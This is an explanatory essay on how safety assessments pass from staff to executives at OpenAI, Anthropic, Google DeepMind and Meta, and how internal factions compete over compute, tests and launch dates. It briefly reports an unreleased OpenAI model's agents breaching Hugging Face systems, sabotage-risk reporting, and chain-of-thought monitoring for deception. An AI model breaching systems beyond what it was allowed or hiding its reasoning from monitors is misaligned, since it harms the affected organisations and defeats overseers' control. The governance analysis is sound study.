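# How internal factions shape the safety assessments that reach AI company leaders

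## How a safety assessment reaches the people who decide

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before one of them releases a major new model, and increasingly before its own employees start using it, staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. They use the results to write a safety assessment, which is a judgement of how dangerous the model is and whether its protections are sufficient. The assessment goes to a handful of executives, who make the go/no-go decision on whether to proceed with training, internal use or release.

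The people who contribute to a safety assessment do not all want the same thing from it. Some have a launch date to meet, and others have spent months on a test whose results favor a delay. A faction is a group inside a company that shares an aim on a contested decision and acts together to influence it. Outsiders can rarely observe factions because companies publish their rules and conclusions but very little of the argument in between. The rules are still useful because they specify whose approval a launch needs, and therefore whom everyone else has to persuade. They are good evidence of what a company has committed to do, but much weaker evidence of what happens in the week before a release.

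### From a test result to a decision

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on catastrophic risks, describes evaluations that cover five stages of such a project, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent, with questions on matters like troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. Staff run automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, on every model the policy covers. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI follows up with a slower "deep dive," in which experts may try to extract dangerous help by hand or an outside group may run a study in a real laboratory.

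A model's score depends partly on how hard testers try to draw out its full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software, and it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. Testers can easily fall short of this standard. Anthropic (2026) admits in the public history of its policy that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One round also finished three days late because the teams wanted more time for elicitation. Anthropic thought it probably hadn't badly underestimated its models, and it extended the time allowed between rounds from three months to six so that teams wouldn't have to rush.

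A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a company's policy requires stronger protections. OpenAI has two for each of the three fields it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In biology, a model reaches "High" when it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once connected to laboratory equipment, can complete the whole engineering process without a human. A High model needs adequate protections before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

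No test measures either of those things directly. Each automated evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have crossed the real threshold, and someone must then judge whether it has. OpenAI calls this a holistic judgement on all the available evidence, including evidence about how sound the tests were. Two people can therefore accept the same score and disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy California and European Union law, that it has treated models as over a threshold as a precaution because it could not rule this out. Anthropic, by contrast, determined in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, while conceding that the assessments behind such a finding were "more subjective than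 we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so as not to rely on that finding alone.

If the model in the example has crossed the High threshold, OpenAI's staff turn to safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as refusal training, monitoring or restricted access. They list the plausible ways the proposed release could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each, and choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. They might test refusal training by paying outsiders to try to defeat it, and monitoring by counting how many planted attempts at misuse the monitors catch. A model that might cause harm without a malicious user needs a separate argument, for instance that it lacks the access to do damage or that human and automated overseers would stop it.

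Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it gives no number for "sufficiently". A statement about residual risk therefore includes a finding about how much danger is left and a choice about whether that much is acceptable, which are easy to confuse. A recommendation about what the decision-maker should do needs both the finding and the choice.

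The last document is the system card, which a company publishes with a model to summarise the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for release. Executives base their decisions on internal reports, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes. Cards also change after release. OpenAI (2026) amended the card for GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable model it had broadly released, at least twice in September 2026, once to note that it had updated some alignment evaluations and once to add an appendix on a set of always-on agents built on the model. A system card therefore may not show exactly what the executives saw when they made their decision.

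### What each team contributes

Published policies name few teams and give product and policy staff no formal role in an assessment, so some of the division of labour below is inferred from what the documents require.

Safety staff define the threats, build the evaluations and do most of the drafting. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, the first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, gave this work to a dedicated Preparedness team and set up the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). This staff committee reviews assessments and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

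Research teams train the model and know best how to get good performance from it, so a serious evaluation is hard to run without them. They also bear much of the burden when an assessment goes badly, since a hold on training stops their work. Security teams protect the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up the trained model) and build the closed environments where others test it. OpenAI requires security controls for a High model during development, so security staff can cause a delay long before anyone discusses a launch.

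Product teams shape the proposal that everyone else assesses. The SAG assesses a specific deployment, with particular features, customers and access conditions, rather than a model in the abstract. OpenAI says an existing report can become out of date if the company releases a model's weights, lets customers retrain the model or adds significant new features. A narrower proposal may pass where a broad one would not. Policy staff would normally handle usage rules and government relations, both of which are part of the argument about safeguards.

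Legal staff have a larger written role than either. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for updating the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the company commits to continuing legal and compliance reviews of its risk management. That framework covers risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. A lawyer and a safety researcher at OpenAI can therefore both follow company policy while assessing the same model against different levels of harm.

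Anthropic is fairly open about internal friction over safety work. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) covers how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its models. In the policy, Anthropic says it publishes a list of safety goals because the work needs collaboration, and in some cases sacrifices, from several parts of the company, and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial ...".

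### OpenAI's formal route

Under the current Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives two documents. One of them, the Capabilities Report, contains the results of the automated evaluations and any observations that should affect how a reader interprets them. OpenAI does not name the team that writes it. After reading it, the SAG can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive.

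The Safeguards Report covers the ways in which severe harm could come about in the proposed deployment, the safeguards against each and the evidence that they work. It also includes an assessment of residual risk and any notable limitations in the information. With both reports in hand, the SAG has three options:

- It can find that it is confident the safeguards suffice, and recommend deployment.
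- It can request further evaluation of the safeguards.
- It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend other deployment conditions, or more or better safeguards, that would make them sufficient.

This list does not include a flat recommendation against release. Members who think a model is too dangerous to release have to express that as conditions, which could be strict enough to amount to a refusal. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe risks. The exception is the Critical threshold, at which, under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

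Some of the SAG's less visible powers may matter as much as its recommendations. It approves the threat models that the evaluations are based on. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and a model outside the framework needs neither report.

Under an appendix on decision-making, OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, and the leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. The appendix has no voting rule, so a recommendation could in principle reflect the chair's view even if most members disagreed. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate.

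The leadership then makes the go/no-go decision, decides whether to accept residual risk, and controls the resources for safeguards. It can do all this without the SAG, which, in OpenAI's words, does not have the ability to "filibuster". There is a reasonable case for that rule, since a committee that can block a decision by failing to reach one has an unintended veto. But the rule also makes the SAG's influence depend on whether the leadership, which chose its members, is willing to listen.

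The board of directors has the only formal power in the framework to overrule the chief executive. It may reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works, review decisions and require reports. OpenAI has separately promised the full board periodic briefings on safety and security. The board's power is mainly one of review, and directors can use it only on matters they hear about, largely from the executives they oversee.

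The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a second layer of oversight without changing who decides. In it, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. SAG recommendations inform this record. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for European purposes. For the details of deployment decisions, the document refers readers to the April 2025 appendix.

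### The rewrite announced in August 2026

That appendix may not last much longer. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already in progress. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

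No rewritten framework appears to have come out by early December 2026, but OpenAI changed its practices in the meantime, mostly in training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards) on the latest models it meant to deploy, a continuing hold on its largest planned run, and tighter isolation of its research systems. Under a new rule, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together when automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

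Under the alarm rule, work stops unless staff can clear it, whereas the appendix lets the leadership go ahead without advice from the SAG. But the rule covers only individual training runs and tests, and doesn't change who decides whether to release a model.

Later documents also do not give anyone new decision rights. On 1 September, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing Critical threshold. On 29 September, it issued guidelines for reinforcement learning and was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", as quoted in The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Those guidelines do not apply to internal or external deployment, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers both and sets out protections for research, internal use and release in turn.

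The decision rights in OpenAI's April 2025 framework still seem to be in force. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But GPT-6 Astra reached that level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it in September 2026, apparently without having updated the framework.

### Anthropic's formal route

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, in force since 8 July 2026, the central figure is the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. There is no committee like the SAG. The officer approves decisions on developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, oversees the resources for implementing it and makes judgement calls about its meaning. Staff can report suspected violations to the officer, among other recipients.

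These powers became more important when the policy loosened. In the first RSP, of 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that general commitment in version 3.0, of February 2026, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In most cases, however, whoever approves the assessment now judges whether to stop.

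The main assessment is the risk report, which argues how large the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models are. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, so a report need not coincide with a launch. Anthropic also analyzes a model separately when it publicly releases one that is significantly more capable than its earlier models. It does the same when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, and then has 30 days to publish the analysis. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the review a model undergoes before internal use.

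A risk report goes through these steps:

1. Anthropic's own subject-matter experts assess the risks and write the draft.
2. Colleagues comment on it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The drafters may revise, and they usually seek comments from trusted outsiders too.
3. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who determine whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development or deployment.
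4. The two then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with the power to choose some of the company's directors.

The people who decide should see more of the raw disagreement than they would under OpenAI's process, because they receive the comments with the report. Advising and deciding are less separate, since the officer who oversees the policy also judges whether an assessment under it is good enough and then helps decide on the launch. The procedure names two approvers but has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The drafters must also explain whether the benefits of the models justify the risks, and why, which OpenAI does not list among the required contents of either report to the SAG. An argument about benefits that might otherwise take place in the chief executive's office can therefore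 begin among the drafters.

Anthropic's board and the Trust usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They gain a veto only when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, because both bodies must then explicitly approve the risk report. Such an argument holds that a company's own models add relatively little danger, given the danger other developers' models already pose, and commercial pressure tends to favour it. Whether the argument played a "major" role is itself a matter of judgement, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about the policy's meaning. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, that OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly and that it stays more protective than the rival.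 It has no special approval step for this.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts these veto points among the few commitments in the policy that matter. He also objects that Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, so the whole arrangement depends on trusting the company. Its four revisions between February and July 2026 support his objection. But the chief executive and the officer can only propose a change. The board has to approve it in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic must publish it by the day it takes effect. One of the four revisions strengthened outside checks by giving the Trust the right to request external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

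### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta have published much less about who decides. The descriptions below are based on their 2025 documents, which either company may have revised since.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff run "early warning" evaluations meant to raise an alert before a model reaches such a level. After an alert, they write a response plan, which needs approval from corporate bodies such as the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model has reached a level, it can go on general release only after the appropriate governance body has judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The September 2025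 version extended such reviews to some large-scale internal uses. The framework does not specify which council acts in a given case or what happens if Google's senior executives disagree with that council, although approval by a council looks more collective than approval by a chief executive.

Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and assesses how much a model would contribute to a specific scenario that leads to one. It commits to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such a scenario if it cannot reduce the risk, and not to release a model that would significantly help with one. Internal and external researchers supply the evidence, and senior decision-makers review it and classify the risk. Meta does not give the decision-makers' job titles, and it does not describe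 a separate advisory committee or any board power to reverse their decisions.

| Company | Who writes the assessment | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 text) | Staff whose team the framework does not name | The SAG, with the chair having the final say | The chief executive or a designated person, with or without the SAG | The board, which may reverse a decision |
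| Anthropic (July 2026 text) | Internal subject-matter experts | No separate body; staff comments accompany the report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is necessary when a marginal-risk argument plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind (2025 texts) | Staff who prepare the response plan and safety case | No separate body named | A corporate governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council | Not stated |
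| Meta (February 2025 text) | Internal staff, with evidence from outside researchers | No separate body named | Senior decision-makers, not identified by office | Not stated |

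## What the factions are and how they compete

A faction forms around a particular disagreement, unlike a team, which a manager creates and which continues when there is nothing to argue about. Members of a faction act together, perhaps by writing a joint proposal or agreeing who will talk to the chief executive. They may come from several teams, and one team may have people on both sides. A company's organisation chart and its rules on who must approve a launch give little idea of who will take which side.

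Someone who objects alone is a dissenter rather than a faction, however senior they are. A temporary alliance is harder to distinguish from a faction because its members act together. But they back the same demand for different reasons, so they are likely to split when someone offers a compromise that satisfies only some of them.

A dispute at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 fits the definition of factional conflict fairly well. OpenAI's reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and staff read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wanted companies to agree not to build models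 whose reasoning people cannot see. He posted an outside researcher's proposal to this effect in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. By August he and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Much of this account comes from Balesni, and it leaves out the case for the new designs.

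Hao and Warzel's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (The Atlantic, 2023) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the company's rival groups "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff. Fortune (2024) described a clash of cultures between earlier employees, who came from AI research or safety and joined a noncommercial laboratory, and the hundreds who arrived after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, many of whom came from product, sales and marketing. A tribe is broader and longer-lasting than a faction. Its members have a similar outlook but may never act together on a decision, although anyone trying to form a faction would probably look for recruits there first.

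### Hard cases

A safety researcher may favour releasing a model because she thinks the tests were sound, or because she thinks wide use will expose flaws that testers would miss. The second reason was part of OpenAI's early case for releasing its systems widely, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* recounts. She belongs to the product team's faction on that decision if she works with them to get the release approved, but she belongs to no faction if she only gives her honest view when asked.

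In 2026, safety staff at OpenAI ended up on different sides over how much access to give an outside investigator. OpenAI had agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate how its agents came to break into Hugging Face. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property, the company told the Journal. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict when someone has to decide which files an investigator may open.

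A product manager's reason for wanting a delay affects how long they will side with the safety researchers. A manager who fears that the model could help someone attack a power grid may stay with them until the end, while one who thinks the product is unreliable will change sides when engineers fix the bugs. Until then, both may ask for the same delay.

At some companies, most obviously Anthropic, all the founders profess concern about safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four other co-founders signed a public statement in July 2026 warning that AI development might accelerate beyond human control. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, said that staff there understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). On his account,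 they believed that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. Two people can agree that AI might kill everyone and still disagree about whether Anthropic makes this less likely by staying in front. Whether an Anthropic employee professes concern is therefore a poor guide to their faction, and what they ask for on a particular decision is a much better one.

### Computing power, staff and the Superalignment dispute

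Factions compete over resources long before anyone drafts a safety assessment. Safety research needs computing power, and so do training new models and serving customers. An executive can turn down a request for processors by arguing that something else comes first, without claiming that the research is unimportant. If researchers lack the computing power to run an experiment, no assessment will include its results.

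The best-known case is OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, under co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. Because OpenAI was acquiring computing power quickly, that amount would soon be a much smaller share of its total. The announcement also did not include a yearly schedule.

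In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had not kept the promise. About six people familiar with the team told him that its computing budget never came close to 20% and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for graphics processors. These sources were unnamed, and their accounts are weaker evidence than allocation records would be.

Leike's own statement supports part of the story. He and Sutskever left OpenAI in the same week that May, and Leike explained his departure in a public thread. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which made crucial research harder and harder. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not say what share of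 the computing power his team received.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied the same weekend. They wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time was not easy, and that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They also said that delaying releases to meet their safety bar was acceptable. They gave no figure for the team's computing power. Axios reported that OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work across the company.

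That may have been a sensible reorganisation, since safety researchers who sit with the people training a model can influence it more directly. But it left nobody with a clear claim to the 20%. The team had probably already lost much of its protection, because Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and lost his board seat when Altman came back.

Staff are a resource too, and a group can lose them without layoffs. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left. Such departures leave the remaining members with fewer people to work on the next evaluation and fewer colleagues who will back an awkward finding.

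### Tests, burden of proof and launch dates

The argument over chain of thought was partly about which tests would be possible. If a model with a new design writes down little of its reasoning, staff can no longer check that reasoning for signs of deception or cheating, and later assessments will lack that evidence however diligent the assessors are. The people who choose the design can therefore in effect rule out some tests before testing starts.

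People can also narrow an investigation by limiting what investigators see. OpenAI eventually allowed METR a limited inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had access to OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The inquiry still had a large effect. Coxon described METR's late-August report as a moment of shock before his resignation. People fight over scope because it is hard to know what a broader inquiry would have found.

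When the evidence is unclear, the decision depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Under that standard, anyone who wants to launch has to produce more evidence. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in the same month and said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Someone at Anthropic who wanted a pause would have had to show that those safeguards were inadequate. The two companies were assessing different models, so the contrast does not prove that either was more careful.

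Employees who otherwise agree can disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, and Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AGI safety at Google, both signed the July 2026 statement. In her public comment, Song put most of the burden on people who would slow development, writing that any decision to do so would need rigorous evidence and broad international consensus, and warning against arbitrary thresholds. Dotiwalla put more of it on developers, writing that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters, and that the world needs the option of a slowdown until they can.

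A launch date has a similar effect. Once a company has set one, anyone who wants more testing has to ask for a delay and take the blame for it, so shortening the tests may be easier. Without a date, the people who want to ship have to argue for shipping. Commercial pressure to set a date was unusually strong in 2026 because both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI more than $1 trillion.

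Even so, both OpenAI and Anthropic changed their schedules. The Astra delay ended in a compromise between people who wanted a launch and people worried about cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly but initially limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI then delayed a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because developers needed more time to meet internal safety standards, as Inc. Russia reported from the company's 18 November announcement. Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. None of these accounts identifies who asked for the delay or who opposed it.

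### Access, allies and the dismissals at OpenAI

Much of Balesni's influence came from where he could post. A proposal in a channel that the chief scientist reads is more likely to succeed than one in a team's own folder, and a conversation with a board member can bypass several layers of management. Korbak had a different kind of access because, by his own account, OpenAI made him its main technical contact with METR. He therefore took part in the exchanges that determined what the investigators learned.

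Executives are even more valuable as allies, because they attend meetings that other staff do not. Dario Amodei was one such ally when he worked at OpenAI. He pushed for a clause in the company's charter that would oblige it to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help that rival instead. According to Tech Brew, which drew on documents reported by The New Yorker, this was his top safety demand during Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. An executive can attach a condition like this to a deal that everyone else wants, while a junior researcher with the same idea can only recommend it.

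By September 2026 the more cautious researchers at OpenAI seemed to have an ally in Pachocki, who had signed the July statement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also worried publicly about an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor.

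In early October, OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. A news site had published details of Astra's design a month earlier, and OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher whose proposal Balesni had circulated. All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, with company secrets removed.

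The two sides give incompatible explanations for the firings. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his persistent warnings about monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" going beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns". They did not describe the breach. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI holds the relevant evidence and companies have ordinary legal reasons not to publish it.

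The three sent their letter to the board, its Safety and Security Committee and the SAG, among others. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed". In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi objects that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. Whatever the reason for their dismissal, sympathy for the group's aims evidently did not protect its members. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. If he is right, forming a faction at OpenAI has become riskier, even for people whose proposals the leadership likes.

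### Going public, and what ethics staff had already learned

Staff who cannot win a dispute inside a company can appeal to people outside it. In June 2024, 13 people, including current and former employees of AI companies, published a letter saying the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the signers wanted companies to lift nondisclosure agreements and let workers raise concerns anonymously. These demands concern how staff can exert influence, since a worker who has signed a nondisclosure agreement cannot credibly threaten to speak.

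Resigning attracts more attention, but the person who resigns loses their access, their say in internal discussions and their ability to run the next test. According to Geo News, OpenAI's Safety Systems team lost an internal critic in September 2026 when David Robinson, a key figure on the team, quit and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic.

Academic studies of ethics staff in technology firms found many of the same difficulties before the current models existed. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with 25 people working on AI ethics, found that staff struggled to get ethics onto the agenda of firms organised around product launches. Ethical concerns did poorly where managers rewarded measurable results, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on. As a result, individuals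 took personal risks when they raised a problem, particularly people from marginalised backgrounds. These difficulties resemble the Superalignment team's, although a safety researcher at OpenAI in 2026 can point to better-developed tests and a written policy.

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and colleagues, 2023) went beyond specialists, surveying 115 people and interviewing 21 about ethical concerns in software work, across five continents and many kinds of organisation. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist. Even engineers in relatively strong positions often lacked the power to resolve them, because their jobs, visas or pay were insecure and because of what their organisations rewarded. The researchers concluded that helping people notice ethical problems was not enough and that workers needed collective power to act on them. Neither study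 can show how common these experiences are, since people who have had a bad time are probably more willing to talk about it. Three years later, AI company employees tried to use the kind of collective power the paper had called for.

### The petition and the resignation

Amodei, Pachocki and Song signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

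The letter's drafters deliberately kept its request narrow, which allowed people with quite different views to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that they separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the threat to human survival. One signer, a Google researcher, wrote that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but that a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Another, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concluded that signing did not mean agreement.

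This temporary alliance was unusual because it did not clearly oppose anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Executives could support it without giving up a launch, since its request was addressed to Washington. The statement may still have made later factions easier to form, because the list of names gave worried engineers some idea of how many colleagues shared their concerns. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to create this kind of common knowledge.

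In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list from 28 July, which has 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter did not give their names, even though several of their bosses had signed. By a slightly later count, reproduced by thezvi and based on LinkedIn headcounts, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These figures are rough. Wang later guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10% of all frontier laboratory employees, compared with 4% in that count, and the share depends heavily on who counts as working at a frontier laboratory.

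One of the signers was Coxon, who resigned in early September. He had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, so he came from the part of the business that safety staff supposedly have to restrain. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners or skip steps in oversight. His account is therefore good evidence of the mood among researchers, but he does not claim to have seen a corrupted assessment.

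Colleagues who stayed supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Messages inside Anthropic were also approving, including one employee's "Jacob took the group chat public," according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. Six of the dozen employees the reporters spoke to across the major companies said some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

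Within days Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to decelerate alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay saying that companies "must slow the pace" of improvement. Both men had reasons to say this apart from the pressure from their staff. Amodei had signed the petition in July, and OpenAI had already slowed Astra. Also, a company that offers to slow down only if every rival does commits itself to very little until they join in.

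### From petition to organising

Some employees wanted something more binding. The week Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She said people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

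*AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published in November on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that a company can replace a striking barista but cannot easily replace a dozen leading AI researchers, so it would have to negotiate with them even if the law did not require it. The post says that US labour law protects two or more workers who act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union. Many safety demands could qualify, such as protection for whistleblowers or adequate staffing of safety teams. Workers could still strike over a purely technical question, such as whether to build a model whose reasoning nobody can read, but the law would not protect them from dismissal.

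Astral Codex Ten also proposes that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic jointly promise to refuse work on such a model. Each company's leaders could then hold back without fearing that the other would go ahead. Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, so a bargain between workers might achieve what executives cannot. Astral Codex Ten concedes that this example may be on the edge of legality. The promise would also do nothing to restrain Meta or Chinese developers. Other suggested demands are closer to the safety assessment. Organised staff could require a company to bring in independent evaluators by a fixed date, or to disclose how it divides its computing power, which would have made the Superalignment promise much easier to check.

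This is a plan by advocates, but there is little public evidence so far that an organised group of employees has changed a go/no-go decision at any of these companies.

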